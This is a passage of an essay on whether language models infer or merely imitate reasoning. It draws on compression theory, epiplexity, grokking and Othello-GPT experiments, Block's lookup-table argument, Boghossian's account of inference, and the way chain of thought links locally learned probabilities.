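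Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has applied this reasoning to language models. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a talk he gave in 2023 for the view that such models approximate Kolmogorov's ideal compressor. His best-known example is a detective novel that withholds the culprit's name until the last word. He argues that a model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who committed the crime.

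Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the novelist may not have made that inference, because she could have picked the murderer first and then planted the clues. A model that solved the mystery would then be making an inference that the novelist never made. Sutskever's example is therefore stronger evidence against premise 2 than the table of sums, but it doesn't show that a good predictor has to recover how the text came about.

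### What the ideal leaves out

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, we could write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable too, so a language model can at best approximate it, and the bound on the predictor's mistakes doesn't carry over to the approximation.

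Data can be hard to predict even when the process that produced it has a very short description. An encryption routine can stretch a small secret key into billions of bits, which the routine and key together fully describe. Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure routines of this kind exist, as cryptographers believe, no efficient predictor without the key can compress those bits by more than a negligible fraction.

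Training also doesn't look for the shortest description. It lowers the log loss, which includes no charge for the length of the model itself. Pan and colleagues use another of Kolmogorov's ideas, the structure function, to describe what a model of limited size should learn:

$$h_X(\alpha) = \min_{M}\{-\log_2 P_M(X) : K(P_M)\le \alpha\}$$

This is the shortest code for the text *X* using any model *M* whose description takes at most α bits. A very small model shortens the code most by learning syntax, which helps predict every sentence. A larger model can shorten it further by learning common facts and then rarer ones. Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others, and found this order. Each size of model had a frequency below which it failed to learn the facts and made up answers. A model may likewise fail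 to learn a rule that helps predict only a few passages, even if the rule is short.

Finally, a cheap rule of thumb may predict almost as well as the real process. Take a predictor for the table of sums that does everything correctly except that it can't tell whether the units column carries a 1. For 128 + 456 it hesitates between 574 and 584. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so it gives the higher answer a probability of 0.45 and the lower one 0.55. Its average cost is

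$$-0.55\log_2 0.55 - 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.99 \text{ bits}$$

per sum. Someone who knew only that the answers lie between 200 and 1,998 would need about 10.8 bits. The faulty predictor thus gets about 91% of the savings available to a perfect adder, while its best guess is wrong 45% of the time.

The detective novel has the same problem on a larger scale. If there are eight equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves three bits out of about 200,000 for the whole novel. A model could save some of those three bits by guessing the least suspicious character, and its average loss would be only slightly higher if it never solved a mystery. Sutskever's conditional may still be right, since a model that reliably named the culprit in new novels would presumably have used the clues. But a low average loss is poor evidence that a model can do this.

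### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information, published in January 2026, that takes the learner's limits into account. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Among all probabilistic models that run within a time limit *T*, they take the one that gives the shortest two-part code for the data *X*:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

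The length of this program, |*P*\*|, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The other term, the expected code length of the data given the program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the learner. Random digits have almost no epiplexity and high entropy, while endless repetition has little of either.

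Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the quantity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate is the regret, the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The more rigorous one counts the bits needed to guide the training of a student network with samples from a teacher network. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

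The clearest demonstration by Finzi and colleagues uses cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules exist. The researchers trained language models to predict the row 48 steps after a random starting row of 64 cells.

| Rule | Course of training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
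|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Loss hardly moved | Low | High |
| 54 | Loss kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

The three programs that generated the data are nearly the same length, but what the models could learn from each depended on how hard its output was to predict with limited computation.

Finzi and colleagues argue that generating a text and predicting it can be different tasks, and that a learner with limited computation may need a longer program to predict the text than to generate it. This answers a common argument that a model can't know more than its source. In that argument, no model can have a lower expected cross-entropy loss than the true distribution, so training can seemingly at best produce a copy of whatever generated the text.

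They tested this with sequences made from eight different symbols. For each symbol, a random table gives the probability of each possible next symbol. The generator shows this table with the entries for some symbols hidden, then writes 512 symbols using the full table, which only requires looking up probabilities. A model predicting the sequence can look up the entries it has been shown, but it has to estimate the hidden ones from what has followed those symbols so far. The trained transformers reached the theoretical loss for doing both, so the transformers had learned a method of estimation that the generator doesn't use.

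In a harder version, the models were given a row of 32 cells with a few cells hidden and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. They learned to do this as well as possible, apparently by trying every possible set of values for the hidden cells and ruling out those that didn't fit. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so this worked only when few cells were hidden.

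These experiments count against premise 2 in its narrow sense, since the estimation method was neither a form of words nor a step the generator took. But they used small, artificial datasets. Finzi and colleagues say it is likely, but haven't proved, that no fixed limit ties the epiplexity of data to the length of the program that generated them. They do prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is much slower than the growth they estimate for natural data. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure helps with any particular task.

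The theory supports Sutskever's side less than it may seem to, because the structure a learner with limited computation finds may be a substitute for the real process. When Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a late state of rule 54 directly, the models seemed to learn about recurring shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Other models, which could write out the intermediate rows first, did worse with little computation. Beyond a certain amount they suddenly did better, and the estimated length of the best program dropped sharply. They had probably learned the simple rule and were applying it step by step. Finzi and colleagues compare this to chain of thought. If the comparison holds, writing out steps can let a network use a rule that it would otherwise have to replace with shortcuts.

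### Procedures inside small networks

Researchers have also examined the insides of small networks to see what they had learned. One much-studied task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all the sums on this 113-hour clock. The network soon got all its training sums right but nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of passes through the data later, it learned to solve the others too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

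Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa* on a circle and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines two numbers with a school identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity holds for sines. Each possible answer *c* gets a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. With a single value of *w*, neighbouring answers get similar scores, so the network adds up the scores for five values. Nanda and colleagues tracked these components through training and found that the circuit began to form long before accuracy on new sums improved. Accuracy jumped suddenly as the network discarded what it had memorised.

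The training data contained only sums, with no trigonometry or worked solutions, so the network can't have copied its method for computing the right function. That method also differs from the one a computer or a schoolchild would use to produce the table.

Grokking might occur because a model runs out of space to memorise, as Morris and colleagues had suggested for text. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested how grokking depends on a model's size. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the possible modular divisions for each of several prime numbers, with ten runs per setting. They also found that such models could memorise about 0.785 bits per parameter, well below Morris and colleagues' figure for larger networks. For the prime 113, the answers to the 6,328 training divisions contain about 43,000 bits, so by this measure a model needs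 about 55,000 parameters to memorise them.

The smallest networks that mastered the task had slightly fewer parameters than this, so they had learned something more compact than a list of answers. But networks with more than enough room to memorise the answers also generalised at once. Delayed generalisation appeared only in larger networks, starting at roughly the size where memorising random answers became as fast as learning division. Across ten primes, the size at which these two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which every run showed a delay, although the delay began at sizes about 32% smaller.

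In these experiments, a network first learned whichever it could learn faster, the table or the rule. Having room for the table wasn't enough to make it memorise. Song and Ye caution that ten primes are few, that the 32% offset changes with the training settings, and that their tests of network depth were inconclusive. Nobody has measured how long the two kinds of learning take on ordinary text.

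Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated legal games of the board game Othello. The lists name squares, such as D3, and never describe the board. A legal move has to trap the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the current colours of the discs. About 0.01% of the trained model's predicted moves were illegal. To check for memorisation, they trained a model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still almost always predicted legal moves in games that began with that move.

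They then trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activations. The probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations to change the colour of one disc. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that board. Nanda and others later found that simpler probes succeed if they are trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

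This is good evidence that predicting text can lead a model to represent things the text never mentions. But Othello is an unusually favourable case. The training text is only about Othello, the board determines exactly which moves are legal, and there were millions of games. Finzi and colleagues found that even the order of the data matters. They trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves is harder when the final board comes first, and the models trained on that order extracted more structure. After fine-tuning, they were better at judging which player was ahead, but not at solving chess puzzles.

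### Good predictions from incoherent maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always produced legal turns and found valid routes between places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' output, it contained streets that don't exist, running in impossible directions and crossing over others. The models were also bad at detours, and closing just 1% of the streets cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about 67%.

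The test behind this result is stricter than checking the next turn. If two routes lead to the same junction, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different junctions, the longer sequences of turns it allows should differ. A model can fail this test and still predict the next turn well, because most single turns are legal at many junctions. When the same test was applied to Othello, a model trained on random games did well, but one trained on tournament games did not, perhaps because skilled players make a narrower range of moves.

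The gap between prediction and explanation is even clearer in a study of orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and its predictions were very accurate. Newton's law of gravitation explains those paths. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

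A defender of Sutskever's argument can reply that this test measures what a model learns easily after further training, and that a model might contain a law without using it on the test. Predicting orbits also hardly required modelling forces, since planets move along smooth ellipses and Kepler predicted their positions before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they asked Othello models to reconstruct boards. The reconstructed board was often wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real one, so the model seemed to keep as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

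In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of ordinary language models, such as Llama 3 8B, that produce the answers to short sums without written steps. They found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer were responsible for most of this ability. Each of these neurons responds to a simple feature of the problem, such as the first number being in a certain range or the answer ending in a certain digit, and raises the probability of answers that fit that feature. The correct answer usually fits more of these features than any other answer, so it ends up as the most probable.

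Such a model is more like the faulty adder above than the Python program. It doesn't look up sums it has seen, and it doesn't depend on any single neuron being right. But it has no general method of carrying that would work for numbers of any length, so it may fail on long sums even if it succeeds on short ones. Together with the modular addition network, this suggests that the training data matter a great deal. A network trained for thousands of passes on nothing but sums may learn an exact procedure, while one trained on web text that contains scattered sums can reduce its loss with many rough procedures.

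People and models may also simplify the world differently. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychology data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, including people's ratings of how typical each item was of its category. People think a robin is a typical bird, for instance, and a bat is not. Shani and colleagues grouped the items by their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words, and scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for the embeddings of isolated words and 0.55 for the best layers inside the models. However, most models' correlations with people's typicality ratings were below 0.2.

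Shani and colleagues also scored each way of grouping items by adding the number of bits needed to encode it to the spread of meanings within each group. By this measure, the models compress more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues think people's categories preserve detail that they need for flexible reasoning, but the measurements don't test that explanation. The typicality scores also come from embeddings of isolated words, before the model's layers have processed them. Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that learns only from which words occur near each other, matched human categories about as well as recent models did. A model can therefore recover the broad outlines of human concepts from simple statistics of text, so agreement at that level is little evidence that it has modelled anything further.

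### Compression and benchmark scores

If compressing text better required a better grasp of what lies behind it, models that compress better should also do better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, checked this with 31 models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model needed for web pages, computer code and mathematics papers chosen to be too recent for the models' training data. Models that needed fewer bits had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The researchers could estimate a model's average score from its compression alone to within about three percentage points.

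The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared compression of web pages with scores in mathematics. They also excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the mathematics analysis, because the models seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions. Those models scored higher than their compression predicted.

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) evaluated 56 open models with a measure that divides the bits a model saves per token by the logarithm of the computation it uses. On code, Google's Gemma 3 models scored 0.04 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 0.22. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 25.7 and the smaller Qwen3 8B scored 57.5. But the measure depends heavily on how a model splits text into tokens. Its correlation with the average amount of text per token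 was above 0.98, and that amount has little to do with what the model knows about the world.

Neither result settles premise 2. Adding data, parameters and computation usually improves both compression and test scores, so the two would rise together whatever the model had learned. Benchmarks mostly count right answers, which a model can produce with either an exact method of addition or a large collection of rough rules. The taxi models would have scored nearly 100% on a test of ordinary routes.

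Another limitation is that the correlation was found in base models. Yuan and colleagues found that training after pretraining makes models worse at compressing ordinary text while improving their performance on other tasks, and that the newest methods, including reinforcement learning, worsen compression the most. The compression score of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, fell from 0.176 to 0.160. A base model's loss still helps to predict how good the finished model will be. But the last stages of training, which produce the long chains of thought now under debate, improve reasoning scores without improving the compression of human text.

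## What it means to imitate reasoning, and what it means to infer

Premise 3 of the argument from compression to imitation is that reproducing patterns of reasoning text is not inference. People use "imitation" both for reciting an answer and for applying a method learned from a teacher, and the premise is much more plausible for reciting.

### Three ways to imitate a multiplication

Suppose a pupil has to work out 47 × 36, and everything she knows about multiplying large numbers comes from a textbook.

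She may remember that the book gives 47 × 36 = 1,692 as an example, and write that down. She is then repeating a stored string, which won't help her with 58 × 36.

She may instead remember the layout of the example. The example multiplies 47 by the last digit of 36 to get 282, multiplies 47 by the first digit and puts a zero on the end to get 1,410, and then adds the two results. She can get 58 × 36 right by putting new numbers into this template. But the template has room for only two digits in the second number, so when she is given 47 × 306, she uses the 6 and the 3, skips the 0 and gets 1,692, which is the answer to 47 × 36.

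Or she may have learned long multiplication as a procedure. She takes the digits of the second number one at a time, starting from the right. For the 6, she works out that 6 × 7 is 42, writes 2 and carries 4. She then adds the 4 to 6 × 4 to get 28, and writes it in front of the 2 to make 282. She does the same with each remaining digit, shifting each result one more place to the left, and then adds up the rows.

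| What the pupil does | 47 × 36 | 58 × 36 | 47 × 306 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stored string | 1,692 | No answer | No answer |
| Fills a template for two digits | 1,692 | 2,088 | 1,692 |
| Carries out long multiplication | 1,692 | 2,088 | 14,382 |

The main difference between the procedure and the template is that with the procedure she repeats the steps for however many digits the problem has. This is partly a difference of degree, since a template with more slots would handle more problems.

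A pupil who does long multiplication is calculating, even though she copied the method from a book and may not know why it works. Part of her calculation is recalling answers she has memorized. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the multiplication tables that children learn as a lookup table, a stored list of answers. A child who memorized all the products of two- and three-digit numbers would never have to work one out, but the three-digit numbers alone would take 810,000 entries. With long multiplication, the 100 products of single digits are enough for numbers of any length.

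Premise 3 is therefore plausible if reproducing a pattern means repeating a string, but false if it includes carrying out a learned procedure. Premise 4 says that a chain of thought only reproduces such patterns, and the argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense. Premise 4 is easy to accept if learned procedures count as patterns, but that is the sense in which premise 3 is false. If only stored strings count, premise 4 needs evidence that models recite their chains of thought, and a model can store only a tiny part of its corpus. The argument seems stronger than it is if the meaning of "reproducing a pattern" changes between the two premises.

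### A machine that looks up every reply

A teacher who saw only the answer 1,692 couldn't tell how the pupil got it. The philosopher Ned Block made a general version of this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a person types.

Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party always makes sense, all written down by programmers. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would talk sensibly for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every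 reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

Such a machine could also print a perfect chain of thought for any problem that fits into the hour, so good output doesn't prove that a system is inferring. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block's reading of the example and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

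Block says that a machine with general principles for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even if it owed those principles to people, just as children have their own intelligence even though their parents helped to form it. He objects to the table because someone had already thought of each reply. The same objection applies to a pupil who recites 1,692 from memory, but not to one who works it out by long multiplication.

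The table would also be impossibly large. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The table's size doesn't affect Block's argument, since a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, but it does matter if we are asking how a real system works.

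The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses lookup tables that store a reply for every possible conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A table for conversations of limited length is finite, but its size grows exponentially with that length. Some philosophers have argued that a compact program that gives the same replies would need representations of abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason, because otherwise we couldn't explain how it could be so small. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but takes no position on whether such a program would have a mind.

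The argument from size applies to multiplication without any theory of minds. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers, while Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A model that large that reliably multiplied randomly chosen ten-digit numbers could not be looking up the answers. But the argument rules out only a complete table of answers. Templates and rough rules take up little space, so a model that is usually right about shorter numbers might be using those.

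Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out before we credit a model with more. They compare the machine to a student who has found the answer key to a test online. Researchers worry about contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, for the same reason. Millière and Buckner think models can recite long passages but can also blend patterns flexibly into new text. They add that many empiricist philosophers have considered flexible copying of abstract patterns a possible basis for intelligence. The second part of their introduction surveys experiments on models' behaviour and internal mechanisms and concludes, with some qualifications, that models do more than retrieve common patterns.

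*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites a small network that learned addition modulo 113 as evidence that language models don't merely memorise answers, but that network was trained only on these sums.

### What inference demands

On the simplest account, a series of steps is inference if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. This condition concerns only the text, so a photocopy of a proof meets it. It also wrongly excludes faulty inferences, which people often make. Someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it must have rained has made an inference, even though a sprinkler could have wet the grass.

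A second account adds a disposition, so that a person infers by a rule if she would draw the conclusions the rule requires across many cases, including ones she has never seen. This distinguishes the pupil who does long multiplication from the one with the template, and experiments can test for the disposition. But Block's machine would also give the right response in every case up to its time limit.

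The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) raises two other objections to explaining rule-following by dispositions in *What is inference?*. First, a person's dispositions are finite, while a rule such as long multiplication covers infinitely many cases. Second, we want to say that the pupil is disposed to write 14,382 because she follows the rule, but following the rule can't explain that disposition if it is nothing more than having it.

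In Boghossian's example of inference, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be inference, the earlier thoughts must do more than cause the conclusion. A habitually depressed person's thought that he is having fun may regularly cause him to think that there is a lot of suffering in the world, but he hasn't inferred the suffering from the fun. Boghossian thinks this case fails his "taking condition", which is that a thinker infers only if he takes his premises to support his conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

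The condition explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even though the step would never lead from truth to falsehood. Without the proof in between, an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

It is hard to say what taking consists of. A story Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows the difficulty with the obvious answer, that it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion. In a version using the rain example, a woman accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but she doesn't conclude that the streets are wet. We ask her to accept a further premise, that if both of those things are true, then the streets are wet. She accepts it but still draws no conclusion. We could then ask her to accept that if all three are true, the streets are wet, and go on like this forever. At some point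 she has to move from the premises to the conclusion without first accepting another premise that the move is allowed.

Boghossian infers that the belief can't be one of the premises. It might be a background belief, but to distinguish that from a premise we would already have to know what it is to base a conclusion on something. He finds problems with several alternatives too. One is that taking could mean following a rule of inference, but to follow a rule deliberately, a person has to recognise that it applies to her case and conclude what it requires of her, which is itself an inference.

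Other philosophers reject the condition, including Wright (2012) in his published reply to Boghossian. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we don't need it to understand what inference is. Children are a difficult case for it. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, decides that the friend wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and looks behind the hedge. He seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of a premise. In a later paper, Boghossian himself says that quick inferences like the one about the rain don't seem to involve a state of taking.

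Someone who accepts the taking condition may say that language models never infer, because they don't take anything to support anything else. But this objection has little to do with compression or imitation, since it would apply equally to a network that had invented long multiplication. Taking is also hard to test for while philosophers disagree about what it is. Boghossian does describe a mechanism that researchers could look for, in which the logical form of some premises activates a stored rule that automatically produces the conclusion. He says this may be exactly how fast, automatic reasoning works, but not the conscious reasoning he wants to explain.

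Another of Boghossian's examples is a problem for the view that inference requires understanding the subject. From the premise that no Malament–Hogarth space-time has a Cauchy surface, he can infer that a particular Malament–Hogarth space-time has none, while knowing very little about either concept. He sees this as a sign of how general our ability to infer is.

### What critics and defenders mean

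In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the "stochastic parrot", the best-known metaphor for imitation by language models. They argued that a model stitches together sequences of words from its training data based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper predates chain-of-thought prompting, and its criticism was about meaning more than inference.

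Unlike Block's machine, a stochastic parrot recombines phrases. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the claim that models use look-up tables. In the first, the table would have to be infinitely long. In the second, which is closer to the parrot, a model draws at random from a table it has learned from combinations of tokens in its training data.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models generate text stochastically but appear to use abduction, which is inference from an observation to something that would explain it, such as from a wet lawn to overnight rain. In one of their invented exchanges, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then adds that the battery is the most likely cause based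 on the user's description, although the user has described nothing except the cold. A mechanic might write this after weighing the evidence, but Floridi and colleagues think the model writes it because people often end explanations that way.

They accept that models recombine familiar pieces in new ways, but prefer to call this statistical inference. They compare a model that outperforms people on a test to a student who has seen many worked solutions. The student can solve a new problem in the same format but may fail if the problem has a twist.

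The comparison with the student supports Floridi and colleagues' case better than the claim about a stochastic core does. A program could do long multiplication, give the correct next digit a probability of 0.99 and then sample from its probabilities. Its output would be stochastic, but it would still have calculated the digit. They also point out that models propose explanations without testing them against the world. That distinguishes a model from a mechanic who looks under the bonnet, but not from one who gives advice over the phone. In arithmetic, a reasoner can check a result without observing the world.

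Shao and Cheng, who call chain of thought constrained imitation, define imitation as reproducing patterns, styles and structures from the training data. This definition covers both reciting 1,692 from memory and working it out by long multiplication. They add that a model can imitate a pattern without understanding the principles behind it, just as a robot arm can copy a welder's movements without understanding metallurgy. But the arm would still be welding if it made sound joints on new pieces of metal.

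They also suggest that chain of thought may be fast, intuitive thinking that copies the format of slow, deliberate thinking, a distinction popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Boghossian places the rain inference between the two and calls it "System 1.5". If he is right, an inference can be quick and almost automatic.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie argue that a system that learned to reason by imitating people can really reason. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and say that it can be purely a matter of behaviour. Children learn much of their reasoning by imitation, they point out, and adults often use shortcuts without grasping the principles behind them. They agree with critics that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models, and that newer ones still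 lack common sense and make brittle mistakes.

Kempt and Lavie's main reason for abandoning the parrot metaphor is that reasoning models, unlike parrots, can learn from their own output. This is a better argument than the appeal to behaviour, because Block's machine could behave in the same way. They could exclude that machine by saying it doesn't rely on its own intellectual capacity, but then they would need to look at how the output came about. A model that prints "wait" and a correction may have found an error, or may have learned that solutions often contain corrections.

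### Whether people would pass Shao and Cheng's criteria

Shao and Cheng list five characteristics of what they call true reasoning:

1. Systematicity and compositionality, the ability to understand and produce new combinations of known concepts and rules.
2. Abstract manipulation, which means working with variables and symbols regardless of their surface form.
3. Causal understanding, including reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances.
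4. Logical consistency, including the ability to find and correct inconsistencies in unfamiliar contexts.
5. Robust generalisation to problems whose structure differs from that of the problems seen in training.

People can do all of these things, but not reliably. In a test the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people get the answer, A and 7, wrong. They do much better when a rule with the same logical structure is about who may drink alcohol, so their reasoning depends on what the rule is about.

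Logical consistency is difficult even for experts. Gottlob Frege, whose description of inference Boghossian adapted, wrongly believed that his own formal system was consistent, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* mentions. Kempt and Lavie add that most people don't reason like Aristotle or Newton, so it would be odd to expect a model to.

Shao and Cheng's imagined test of arithmetic in an unfamiliar notation is also unfair. A person couldn't derive the rules from first principles either, because which mark stands for seven is a convention. In a fair test, both the person and the model would get the rules, or enough examples to work them out, and then new problems to solve.

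Shao and Cheng could reply that people's failures are often slips. Many people correct their mistakes when given more time, a pencil or a hint, and Floridi and colleagues note that people can learn to recognise fallacies. This defence is reasonable, but we should then also ask whether models recover when they can write more steps or get a hint. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that more capable models tend to approach or match human error patterns on many reasoning tasks. Two different processes can produce the same errors, though, so shared mistakes don't settle whether models infer or imitate.

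The criteria also describe a good reasoner rather than what makes a particular step an inference. The pupil doing long multiplication is still working out 47 × 36, even though she doesn't need any causal understanding and may be unable to adapt her method to problems with a different structure.

### Questions that experiments can answer

Shao and Cheng agree with their opponents that models learned the form of their steps from human text and that the models' reasoning is brittle. They still disagree, partly about which processes count as reasoning, which no experiment can decide. But both sides also make claims about what models do, and the multiplication example suggests five ways to test those claims.

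1. Where do the steps come from? If the textbook contains 47 × 36 with its working, the pupil may have recited it. If it doesn't, she must have put the steps together from things she learned elsewhere in the book.
2. Does accuracy follow similarity to the corpus? The template fails on 47 × 306, while long multiplication does not. Some researchers call chain of thought a mirage because they find failures like the template's.
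3. Do the steps have to be valid for the answer to be right? If a pupil's working is nonsense but her answer is still 1,692, she probably didn't get the answer by following valid steps.
4. Do the steps cause the answer? If we change the 282 in the working to 292, a pupil who relies on it will answer 1,702. One who already knew the answer will still write 1,692.
5. Do the results go beyond the corpus? Almost any product of two twenty-digit numbers is new, so a new answer alone shows little more than that the pupil didn't recite it. A correct method that isn't in the textbook would be better evidence that she can do more than apply what she was taught.

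## How steps learned from text can yield answers the text does not contain

A pupil whose textbook doesn't contain 47 × 36 can still solve it by combining what the book teaches on different pages, such as single-digit products and the rule for carrying. A language model may combine parts of its training text in a similar way. Theorists have given two reasons why writing out steps would help it do this, and other researchers have tried to trace models' solutions back to the documents that influenced them.

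### Connecting things that never appear together

Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but pages on countries rarely mention the capital's climate. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use this example to explain why chains of thought help. Most documents cover a few closely related topics, so a model gets much more practice at predicting one thing from another when the two often appear together. If someone asks about the climate of France's capital, the model may do better by first writing that the capital is Paris, because it has had plenty of practice linking France with Paris and Paris with its climate.

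Suppose the training text often mentions A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Suppose also that C depends on A only through B, so that once we know whether B is true, A tells us nothing more about C. The model has learned from the text that P(B|A) = 0.9, P(C|B) = 0.8 and P(C|not B) = 0.1. Chaining these gives

$$P(C\mid A) = 0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.73$$

A model that writes out its steps does this calculation by sampling. Given A, it writes "B" nine times out of ten and "not B" the rest of the time. It then gives C a probability of 0.8 if it wrote "B" and 0.1 if it wrote "not B". Over many samples, the average is 0.73.

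A model that answers directly has no examples of A with C to go on, so it tends to fall back on how common C is overall. If B is true 55% of the time, that is

$$P(C) = 0.55\times 0.8 + 0.45\times 0.1 = 0.485$$

The direct guess puts the probability of C slightly below one half, while the chain puts it at 0.73. That figure appears nowhere in the text, although the text contains everything needed to calculate it.

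Prystawski and colleagues tested this on small transformers. They generated random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influence others directly, and selected ten. For each network, they trained a model on a million samples, which listed variables and their values in lines such as "X42=1". Each sample covered one variable and its near neighbours in the network, with about a fifth of them left out at random. They also kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables from appearing in the same sample.

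They then gave each model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked for the probability of the other. The estimates were significantly more accurate when the model first wrote values for variables that lay between the two. This was true whether the researchers or the model chose those variables. The estimates were significantly less accurate when the model wrote values for irrelevant variables. When the models answered directly, their estimates stayed close to the variable's overall frequency, as in the example above.

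The benefit of reasoning in steps depended on the training data. It almost disappeared when each sample listed nearly all the variables. Steps also failed to help when the variables in a sample had little influence on each other, because the model had no reliable relationships to reason through. When two variables had often appeared together in local samples, the model's direct answers were already almost perfect, so steps could add little.

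A model trained on local samples and allowed to write its own steps closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do equally well without steps.

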